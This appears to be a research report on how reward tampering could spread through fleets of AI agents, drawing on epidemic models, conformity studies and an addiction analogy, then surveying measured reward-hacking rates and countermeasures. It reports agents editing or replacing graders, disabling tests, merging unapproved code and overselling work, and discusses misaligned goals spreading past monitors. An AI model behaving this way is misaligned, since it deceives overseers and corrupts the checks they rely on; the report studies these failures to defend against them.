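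In the same study, researchers tried to make agents less truthful. In a chain of three agents, accuracy differed between the most and least truthful settings by 1.8 percentage points for the first agent, 1.5 for the second and 1.3 for the third. The models were small and older, and the effect was slight even in the first agent.

Fading can stop an outbreak that looks dangerous at first. Suppose a seed leads 1.2 agents to tamper on average, but the reproduction number falls by 20% with each generation. It drops to 0.96 in the second generation and 0.77 in the third, and the average outbreak ends after about five cases. A developer who measured only the first step would have expected the outbreak to grow.

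Agents may also respond to what most of the others are doing, instead of to a single example. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents choosing between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw everyone else's opinion and stated its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion closely followed

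P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

In this formula, m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own preference. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

In an invented example, the first option is honest work, the second is tampering, β = 2, and the agents have a mild preference for honesty (h = 0.2). If the fleet starts out honest, the tampering rate settles at about 1%. If more than roughly 70% of the agents are ever tampering at once, it settles at about 94%. The same agents under the same conditions therefore have two stable tampering rates, and a developer who had seen 1% for months would have no sign that 94% was also possible.

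A single seed cannot move such a fleet from one rate to the other. A shared trigger might, because it can make many agents tamper at once, and the high rate could persist after the trigger is gone. De Marzo and colleagues saw similar persistence in opinions. They added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after those agents were removed. For another pair of opinions, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers estimate that a group can hold an opinion against its model's own preference for a long time in about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

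In *Indirect tipping* (2026), a study of competing conventions, the number of committed agents needed also varies from none to a majority. A population that seems stable under direct pressure may still change through an intermediate convention. For instance, agents in a coding fleet might first get used to skipping slow tests and later start editing tests that fail.

These agents lose nothing by stating an opinion, and they have no task to finish. It is therefore an open question whether agents would follow a majority that tampers.

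### Communication that helps and harms

An operator could prevent contagion by stopping agents from communicating, but the agents could then no longer check each other's answers. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) worked out when a network can have enough communication to be accurate and still be below the epidemic threshold. They studied the spread of false claims, not tampering.

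Accuracy sets a minimum number of neighbours. Each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, which the model assumes to be independent. Let k* be the smallest number of neighbours that makes this vote accurate enough. Contagion sets a maximum. If every agent has k neighbours, each neighbour receives an average of τ exposures from a mistaken agent, and each exposure leads to adoption with probability q, then R₀ is qτk. Both conditions hold only if

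k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and need to reach 90%. That takes 16 neighbours each. With τ = 0.12, the three adoption probabilities they consider give quite different answers:

| Probability of adopting a false claim | Neighbours needed for accuracy | Neighbours allowed by the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 | Any number |
| 1/3 | 16 | Fewer than 25 |
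| 2/3 | 16 | Fewer than 12.5 |

In the last row, no network meets both conditions, and the operator would have to make agents more sceptical or correct errors faster. In real fleets, the range of networks that meet both conditions is probably narrower than the table shows, because agents on the same or similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Each vote then adds less information, which raises the minimum number of neighbours.

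How R₀ changes as agents gain neighbours depends on how they divide their attention. If each agent has a fixed amount of communication to share among its neighbours, adding neighbours weakens every link, and R₀ stays the same however dense the network is. But if agents all read a shared message board in full, each new reader adds to the exposure.

For a small fleet, the threshold is also less abrupt than the formula implies. Niu and colleagues simulated the 32 agents with an adoption probability of one-third. As R₀ rose from 0.64, below the threshold, to 1.20, above it, the chance that an error reached at least seven agents rose from 4.6% to 19.6%.

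They also tested six agents running on Grok 4.3, and planted a false claim in one of them. On average, a third of that agent's neighbours adopted the claim, whether each agent had two neighbours (0.67 misled), four (1.33) or five (1.67). The researchers had told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and the model always trusted the more reliable one. The design therefore determined what proportion would adopt the claim, which makes the result less informative than it looks.

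When all six agents were connected, the claim misled an average of 1.67 agents at the first step, which looks like runaway growth. It then stopped spreading because every agent that was going to believe it already did. If susceptibility depends on lasting differences between agents rather than chance, an early reproduction number can greatly overstate the final size of an outbreak.

### Whether tampering would spread like an idea

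Unlike devotion to whales, tampering helps the agent that adopts it, because an agent stuck on an impossible task can edit the test and report success. Training may also make agents more receptive to tampering, since Højmark and colleagues found that a model became more responsive to its grader over a reinforcement learning run. Vaid's results fit this explanation, although they come from one faulty test.

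A tampering trick can also spread without instructions to pass it on. The agent may leave the edited test in a shared folder, where the next agent finds it. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the warning in *Mind Viruses* stopped the spread because every successful idea they could produce depended on explicit instructions to spread it. A useful hint in another agent's notes would not contain such instructions. A warning that described tampering itself might work, but the experiment did not test this.

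On the other side, a trick is useful only to an agent that can carry it out. If d counts all the sessions that receive the idea, then

R₀ = d × share of recipients able to tamper in that way × q

If each agent has three contacts and only 10% of recipients can edit their tests, R₀ cannot exceed 0.3, however willing the agents are to tamper. Locking tests therefore works like immunisation, and it protects even agents that would not have resisted the idea. The calculation assumes that agents meet at random, but agents that share a folder probably also share its editable tests, so R₀ within one project could be several times the fleet's average.

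### Why tests before release can miss spread

Developers usually test a model before release and use the results to predict how it will behave afterwards. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is unsafe if bad behaviour can spread during use. A model might start with mostly good aims and adopt dangerous ones only in rare situations that the tests did not include, such as an unusually ambitious real task. Those aims could then spread to other agents through shared code, memory files or the internet.

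The essay focuses on long-term goals, which are especially likely to spread because an agent with such a goal has reason to recruit others to it. It considers this the most plausible near-term way for a company's agents to become consistently hostile to the company's interests, since an agent that turns hostile only after release does not have to hide its hostility throughout training and testing. The essay also says that the danger is still quite unlikely with current systems, which are not good enough at long-term planning or at avoiding notice. Of the company reports it reviews, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos discusses such spread, and that report relies on much the same limitation.

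The argument about testing applies to tampering even if no agent has a long-term goal. If the seed risk is one in 100,000, a developer who tests 1,000 agents separately has about a 1% chance of seeing even one case. If a case did appear, the tampering agent would have no other agents to influence, so the developer would learn nothing about R₀.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by planting a case of tampering in a test fleet and counting how many agents copy it, rather than waiting for a rare case to arise on its own. But a new test fleet lacks the months of notes and shared files that a real one gathers. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* points out that even a large artificial memory would lack the long history in which agents repeatedly decided what to keep. The essay calls the risk speculative because there were no clear examples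 of it at the time.

Redwood Research's proposals include repeating safety tests during deployment, dividing the fleet's long-term memory into separate stores and periodically deleting it. Deletion returns agents to close to the state the developer tested, but it also removes any useful knowledge they had built up. Redwood Research also suggests using a monitor with no access to the fleet's memory, so that it cannot pick up a habit from there, though it may miss some bad actions because it lacks the same context.

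## Whether drug addiction is a good comparison

A drug can produce a reward signal in the brain without the food or company that would normally cause it, much as an AI agent that edits a test can get a high score without writing working code. Behzadan and colleagues relied on this resemblance when they put a "drug" fruit in the game of Snake. Researchers have also surveyed drug use in whole populations for decades, while comparable data on reward tampering don't yet exist. The addiction data are useful for understanding AI agents only to the extent that the two cases are alike.

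### How a shortcut to reward takes hold

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. Olds noticed the effect when a rat kept returning to the place where he had last given it a quarter-second burst of current, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999). In later experiments, rats could stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. Some pressed it up to 5,000 times an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's textbook caption *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

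The experimenters gave these rats the electrode and the lever. The experiments therefore show how strongly a shortcut can affect an animal that has one, but not how many animals would find one on their own.

Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed a mechanism for drugs. It starts from temporal-difference learning, in which a learner keeps a value V for each situation, an estimate of the reward still to come. After each step, the learner compares what it got with what it expected. If R is the reward received, and we ignore any discount for delay, the prediction error δ is

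δ = R + V(next situation) − V(present situation)

The learner then adds a fraction of δ to the value of the present situation. Once the value is accurate, δ is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think that brief rises in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carry this error signal. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish added a surge D that no prediction can cancel:

δ = the larger of [R + V(next) − V(present) + D] and D

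Suppose an ordinary reward and a drug are both worth 1, the drug adds a surge of 0.2, and the learner adds half of each error to the value. (Redish's own simulations used a surge of 0.025, which would take longer to show.)

| Experience | Ordinary reward: error | Ordinary reward: new value | Drug: error | Drug: new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2nd | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
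| 3rd | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4th | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 5th | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 100th | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 10.75 |

The drug is different because the minimum error of D raises its value by 0.1 every time the learner takes it. Without that minimum, the value would settle at 1.2, and the drug would be only a slightly better reward. Learners in this model choose each option in proportion to its value. If this learner were offered an alternative worth 2, it would take the drug 38% of the time after five experiences of the drug and 84% after a hundred, although the alternative is the larger reward.

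Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit in a real brain, and got similar results from a version in which the drug's effect weakens with use. The model explains some familiar facts, such as that drug users respond to price, but less than buyers of ordinary goods do. In the model, cocaine always produces an error signal, so animals should keep learning about new cues for cocaine even when an old cue already predicts it. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 but found that the old cue blocked learning about the new one, as it does with food.

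### How many users become dependent

*Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) used interviews with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. It counted people as dependent if they had ever shown at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal symptoms or failed attempts to stop, for a month or repeatedly over a longer period. *Probability and Predictors of Transition From First Use to Dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) used a later survey to estimate the chance that a user would ever become dependent. Drug Policy Facts, a reference site, quotes the second paper's figures for the ten years after first use.

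| Substance | Ever used it (Anthony) | Users dependent by the time of the survey (Anthony) | Users dependent within ten years (Lopez-Quintero) | Users dependent over a lifetime (Lopez-Quintero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 75.6% | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 91.5% | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 16.2% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 46.3% | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |
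| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% | – | – |

For every substance except nicotine, most users never become dependent. The number of dependent people depends as much on how many try a drug as on how likely users are to become dependent. Heroin users were about two and a half times as likely to become dependent as cannabis users, but cannabis accounted for about ten times as many dependent people because about 30 times as many people had tried it.

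How addictive a drug looks can depend heavily on the length of observation. Nicotine and cocaine look about equally addictive ten years after first use, but over a lifetime the share of users who become dependent is three times as high for nicotine. Half of all cases of cocaine dependence appear within about four years of first use, compared with about 27 years for nicotine. The two surveys also seem to have defined users differently. Anthony and colleagues counted anyone who had smoked even once, but the later survey had far fewer nicotine users relative to drinkers, so it probably left out people who had only tried a cigarette.

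Dependence is also more common among frequent users. Cougle and colleagues (2016), in *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users*, found that 49.9% of people who used cocaine weekly were dependent, compared with about a fifth of all users in the surveys above. This does not prove that weekly use causes dependence, because dependence can also lead people to use cocaine weekly.

In the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, the source of the newest American figures, 15.3% of people aged 12 or older had a substance use disorder in the past year, down from 16.7% in 2021 (SAMHSA, *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health*, 2026). The survey's figures imply that 31% of past-year marijuana users had a marijuana use disorder, over three times the share of cannabis users in the older surveys who ever became dependent. The two shares are not directly comparable,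 because past-year users exclude people who tried marijuana once, years ago, and "use disorder" covers milder cases than "dependence" did.

Worldwide, 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2% of those aged 15 to 64, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). This is a rate of use, not of dependence. In the United States, 56.0% of people aged 12 or older drank, smoked, vaped or took an illicit drug in the past month, nearly four times the share with a substance use disorder. A fleet's tampering rate is closer to a rate of use, because an agent counts as tampering after editing a single test, whereas smoking one cigarette does not make a person dependent. The counterpart of dependence would be the share of agents that, having tampered once, keep doing so even when it puts them at some disadvantage.

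### The same soldiers in two settings

Lee Robins, an American sociologist, led the best-known study of what happens when drug users change their surroundings. In Vietnam, American soldiers could buy pure heroin cheaply and easily. Robins's team interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had come home in September 1971, most of a year after their return. These are the approximate results for the army's returning men as a whole, with the last row calculated from the other two:

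| | In Vietnam | Since returning |
|---|---|---|
| Used narcotics | 43% | 10% |
| Became addicted | 20% | 1% |
| Became addicted, among users | 47% | 10% |

The addiction rate fell about twentyfold. In the terms used for tampering, exposure and the risk among those exposed each fell by a factor of a little over four. Of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam, around half used narcotics again at some point, but only about 5% became addicted again in the first year and about 12% within three years.

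The men's genes did not change when they went home, so differences in constitution cannot explain the fall. But the move changed many things at once, including the price of heroin, the risk of arrest, the company the men kept and the strain of the war. The study shows that setting can matter enormously, but not which part of it mattered. Vaid's experiments on AI agents made a cleaner comparison, since the weights stayed the same and the cheating rate rose from 7% to 94% when agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

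Robins's results do not mean that constitution is unimportant, because more than half of the men who used narcotics in Vietnam did not become addicted there. Twin studies give a rough measure of its role. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a population that comes from genetic differences, is

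heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If those correlations were 0.5 and 0.25, heritability would be 50%. A 2015 review of twin and adoption studies by Verhulst, Neale and Kendler estimated the heritability of alcohol use disorders at about 50%, and estimates for other drugs mostly lie between 40% and 70%. Heritability can be high even when setting has a large effect. If a government removed all alcohol from a country, alcohol dependence would disappear there, whatever genes people had.

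### People vary and copies do not

An agent's weights are the closest thing it has to genes. In a fleet running on one model, every agent has the same weights, so differences in weights explain none of the variation in tampering between agents. The heritability of tampering in that fleet is therefore zero, even if a different model would never have tampered.

Anthony and colleagues report that 15.4% of drinkers became dependent, a figure that averages over people at high risk and people at almost none. Agents running on one model all share the same predisposition, so surveying thousands of them is more like following one drinker through thousands of evenings. The nearest AI equivalent of the drinking survey would be a survey of many models, with each model counted once.

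For this reason, and because tampering is a different behaviour in a different kind of system, we can't use human addiction rates to estimate how large an AI rate should be. Even among drugs, the lifetime risk ranges from 9% to 68%. A developer also can't assume that most exposed agents will resist tampering because most drinkers resist addiction, given the 94% rate in Vaid's experiments. But in both people and AI systems, exposure alone rarely determines the outcome, and a different setting can greatly change the rate without any change in the individuals.

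Recovery from addiction differs from anything that happens to an agent. In the 2025 survey, 73.0% of adults who said they had ever had a drug or alcohol problem considered themselves recovered or in recovery. *Probability and predictors of remission* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) estimated that half of people with cocaine dependence recover within about five years, and half of those with nicotine dependence within about 26. An operator can stop an agent and start a fresh copy in seconds. But the copy has the same weights, so if it gets the same impossible task and the same editable test, it is just as likely to tamper as the first agent was at the start.

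According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *World Drug Report 2026*, only one in 12 people with drug use disorders is in treatment. A doctor who sees only patients may conclude that addiction is nearly always severe and lasting, because people who stop on their own never come to the clinic. An engineer who sees only the reward tampering that caused trouble also sees a selected set of cases.

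### Reward acts on weights only during training

Redish's mechanism depends on learning from each experience. A rat's brain changes when the rat presses the lever, and a drug user's brain changes with each dose. A deployed agent usually runs on fixed weights. If it edits a test and receives a perfect score, its weights don't change, and the next copy with an empty context starts in the same state.

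Addiction and tampering should therefore develop differently over time. The drug's value in the table above grew with every use. In a fleet with fixed weights, fresh contexts and an unchanging mix of tasks, the tampering rate should stay constant across sessions. If it rises, the operator should look for anything that carries experience between sessions, such as notes or shared files.

The comparison is closer during reinforcement learning, because a high score changes the model's weights and can make tampering more likely. But the model, rather than any single agent, then comes to resemble a drug user, and every agent that later runs on those weights has the same tendency to tamper. As with OpenAI's goblins, the next version could pick up the tendency too if a developer trained it on those agents' output.

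Even in training, a tampered score behaves more like Redish's ordinary reward than like the drug. Suppose honest work scores 0.5 on average and editing the test scores 1. A learning algorithm that predicts scores will come to expect 1 from editing the test, and the prediction error will fall to zero. The agent keeps tampering because 1 is more than 0.5, not because the value of tampering keeps growing. To reproduce the drug's effect, the agent would have to interfere with how the error is calculated, so that every outcome looked better than expected.

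Redish calls addiction inherently irrational because the addict comes to reject larger rewards for smaller ones. A tampering agent usually gets the larger reward, at least by the score used to train it. This suggests that some remedies for tampering will work better than the equivalent remedies for addiction. Once editing a test scores lower than honest work, further training should weaken the habit, whereas in Redish's model a heavy user may keep choosing the drug long after it has become the worse option.

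### Disease, choice and susceptibility

Calling an agent "susceptible" borrows from one side of an old dispute about addiction. Redish (2021) recounts in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that early definitions blamed addiction on a lack of will and treated it as a moral failing, while later ones treated it as a disease. On the disease view, addiction happens to a person, with a probability that depends on biology and exposure. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning models fit this view, and suggests that they may match people's experience of addiction very poorly.

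The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* that addicts' drug use remains voluntary, because it responds to incentives much as other behaviour does. Lewis (2011) reviews his argument in *Dopamine and the Neural "Now"*. The Vietnam study supports Heyman, since most of the addicted men stopped when their circumstances changed. So does evidence cited by Redish that people choose less cocaine when researchers offer them more money instead. But responding to incentives doesn't show that someone is in full control, since in Redish's model even a heavy user responds to a better alternative, though less than before.

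Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, take a middle position. They accept that people cannot directly control the dopamine system, but deny that this leaves people unable to control how it influences their actions. They compare this to perception, where people can do little to change how things look to them but can still decide what to do about it.

The dispute matters in practice for tampering, even if nobody settles whether an agent really chooses. If tampering is like catching a disease, a developer should measure its probability under each exposure and reduce the exposures. If it is more like a choice, the probability also depends on what the agent expects to happen when it does not tamper. Suppose 20% of agents tamper when they have an impossible task and an editable test. The developer tells a random half of them that an honest report of failure will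 count as a success, and only 5% of that half tamper. Three-quarters of the apparent susceptibility was then a response to how the agents expected an honest report of failure to be treated.

The results of Højmark and colleagues suggest that some models would respond in this way. The late checkpoint they tested was far more likely to break its promise when its training documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task than when they described one that rewarded honesty. Breaking a promise is not tampering, and the researchers changed the model's beliefs through training rather than through a prompt. Still, a gap that large is a good reason to treat the expected consequences of an honest failure as part of the exposure. Otherwise, two fleets with the same model, tasks and editable tests may seem to differ in susceptibility when the only difference is what their operators told them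 about failing.

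## How often agents tamper and what moves the rate

Published rates of reward hacking range from zero to 100%. Most come from tests that researchers built to make cheating possible or tempting, and few separate reward tampering from other kinds of hacking.

### The first counts

Anthropic's 2024 experiment is one of the few that counted tampering alone. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to a copy of its own reward code, which it had not had during training. The model tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials, a rate of 0.14%, or about one in 730. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is very probably below 0.003%.

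The setting was artificial because the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad for planning. They made no claim about how often commercial models would tamper in realistic conditions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate above 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. Some of these cases were tampering, such as one in which o3 replaced the program that graded its work with a version that always returned a perfect score. METR's totals also include runs in which o3 only found, or tried to find, the reference answer.

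METR then tested whether instructions would help. It added four different sentences or short passages to the prompt for one optimisation task, ran o3 20 times with each version, and counted the runs in which the model's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
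| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, 70% and 95% are 14 and 19 runs, a difference that chance could produce. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking for intended methods makes hacking more common, but it does show that o3 planned to hack in most runs whatever METR asked. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention. The people who tried METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had hacked in a similar way.

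### Impossible tasks and feasible ones

Cheating is easy to count on an impossible task, because an agent can pass only by cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the unit tests in two existing sets of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. For example, a test might expect a function to return 3 where the specification requires 2. The researchers told agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but gave them write access to the test files.

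OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software spread over many files. It passed only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of short, self-contained problems. The researchers had altered a single expected value in both cases. But the SWE-bench agents also had more tools, so the difference may not come from the tasks alone.

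How much of this was tampering depends on the model. In a version of SWE-bench with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%. Claude models did so mainly by editing the tests, which accounted for over 79% of their classified cases. GPT-5 divided its cheating among four methods, each with a share above 14%:

- editing the tests
- making every comparison come out as equal
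- keeping a hidden record so that the same input could give different outputs
- recognising the test cases and returning the expected answers

If those shares hold for the 54% and 50% figures, Opus 4.1 edited tests in at least about 40% of tasks, and GPT-5 in between 8% and 31%. Two models can therefore reward hack at nearly the same rate but tamper at quite different rates.

Agents also cheat when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in data processing, log analysis and similar work. In one case, an agent that had to extract identifiers from a large log found a file of precomputed answers beside it and copied them. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

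Tampering made up 19% of the exploits. Thaman gives an average exploit rate of 6.5%, although the plain average of the 13 models' rates is 4.6%. With either average, agents tampered in roughly 1% of runs. The lowest rates are the least reliable. A model with no recorded exploits could still have a true rate of up to 1.3%. Some of Thaman's rates for individual task families, such as 0.3%, are lower than a single case would produce in the number of runs described.

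### How the definition changes the count

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the model broke no explicit rule, because an unintended solution still spoils the measurement. This definition covers much that is not tampering.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes an audit by the coding company Cursor. Many coding benchmarks use real bugs that have since been fixed, so an agent can sometimes find the fix online or in the project's history. Cursor used an AI auditor to review Claude Opus 4.8 Max's work on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions. The tests still worked as designed, so this was hacking without tampering. The 63% also excludes failed attempts. If the model had solved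 80% of the tasks, it would have retrieved the fix and succeeded in about 50% of all attempts.

Other counts mix several kinds of cheating or give no rate. Rogero cites a METR report on early 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often by trying to steal the grading rubric. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software, but did not publish the rate.

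METR's results show that cheating can greatly distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a reliable measure of the model's ability.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, avoid judging individual runs. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database, with visible tests for each feature. They then ran hidden tests that combined those features, as an ordinary user would. Their measure is

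reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passes all the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 percentage points. One agent had a gap because it wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that built each feature honestly and failed to make them work together would also have a gap, so the measure counts some incompetence as hacking. It also does not measure how often agents tampered.

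### Real coding sessions

Rogero also cites an August 2026 study in which Transluce, an AI research organisation, examined coding agents in ordinary use. Transluce used a language model to judge 8,600 transcripts, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from its own work. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely weakened monitoring or review without permission, for example by disabling tests or merging code that nobody had approved. In 1.8% of them, it severely oversold its work, for example by claiming an approval that no reviewer had given.

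These are not rates of reward tampering. A user's coding session normally has no reward, although disabling a test so that faulty work passes is very close to tampering. Merging unapproved code does not change any score, and overselling misleads the user without interfering with a check. Transluce also counted a case as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, which would exclude a quiet edit to an unimportant test.

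The denominator also includes many sessions that had no review process for the agent to weaken. If only a third of sessions had one, the rate among those sessions would be 5.7%, three times the published figure. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's instructions included explicit review rules.

The main results are as follows, with the unit that each study counted:

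| Source and date | Model | Unit counted | Exposure | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Model trained to game rewards | Trials | Editable reward code | 0.14% | Tampering |
| METR, June 2025 | o3 | Runs | HCAST software tasks | 0.7% | Reward hacking |
| METR, June 2025 | o3 | Runs | RE-Bench, with visible scoring code | Over 30% | Reward hacking |
| METR, June 2025 | o3 | First responses | One optimisation task, five prompts | 70–95% | Plans to hack |
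| Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-5 | Tasks | Impossible SWE-bench tasks | 76% | Reward hacking |
| Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | GPT-5 | Tasks | Impossible LiveCodeBench tasks | 2.9% | Reward hacking |
| METR, cited by Rogero, early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts | Early MirrorCode tasks | About 80% | Attempted reward hacking |
| Thaman, May 2026 | 13 models | Steps or chains of steps | Feasible tasks with shortcuts | 0–13.9% | Reward hacking, about a fifth of it tampering |
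| Zhao and colleagues, May 2026 | Several | Test scores | Large programming tasks | Gap of up to 100 points | Visible score minus hidden score |
| Jain, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Successful solutions | Known repairs within reach | 63% | Retrieved answers |
| METR, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Software tasks | Highest detected, no figure | Reward hacking |
| Transluce, cited by Rogero, August 2026 | Several | Sessions | Real coding work | 1.9% and 1.8% | Severe weakening of review, severe overselling |

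### Harder tasks and visible scoring

Comparisons within a single study are more informative than the range across studies, because researchers can change one condition and keep the others fixed. Thaman wrote a harder version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, from 0.9% to 4.1% for GPT-4o, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that started with lower rates generally had larger proportional increases, so a low rate on easy tasks is a poor guide to the rate on harder ones.

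Uncertainty about success may also matter. When Thaman linked the tasks into chains, the exploit rate rose sharply once the chains reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its honest work will pass. Zhong and colleagues found that feedback on failure had a smaller effect. Letting agents submit several times, with a report on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

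METR suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench partly because it could read the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different agent software, so METR could not isolate the cause. Zhong and colleagues directly changed agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, honest tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access worked well against cheating by Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but less well against models that cheated in other ways.

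Thaman compared four protections, separately and together:

| Protection | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Unpredictable file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% | 20% |
| Less access to files near the task | 4.1% | 37% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% | 32% |
| A separate, protected grader | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

If each protection removed its share of the exploits independently, about 1.3% of runs would still contain one. The measured rate was slightly lower, so the four protections mostly block different routes to an exploit. The agents' success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% without the protections to 82.8% with them. Restricting access is the best-supported way to lower the rate, based on these results and the evaluation lock in *RewardHackingAgents*.

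### Instructions and an honest way out

METR's instructions had little effect, but other instructions have greatly reduced cheating. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt told it to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave them unmodified. It cheated 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flaw in the tests. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the more complex SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

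Zhong and colleagues then let agents report a faulty task by submitting a phrase that flagged it for human attention and ended the run. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. For the two OpenAI models, around four-fifths of the apparent susceptibility came from the lack of an accepted way to stop.

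Threatening a penalty may reduce hacking even when clearer instructions do not. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant repeated METR's optimisation task with o3. The model hacked in all ten runs, and clearer instructions made no difference. When the participant added a sentence saying that any attempt to cheat would lead to disqualification, the model hacked in three of ten runs. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment used only one task and one wording of the threat.

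The same instruction can also affect two models differently. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), gives these rates:

| Impossible task | Model | No instruction against hacking | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
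| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction lowered the newer model's hacking rate in both settings. Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction than without it in the computer-use test, but we can't tell whether that increase was due to chance without knowing the number of runs. An operator who finds wording that works on one model should test it again on the next.

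### Training and model family

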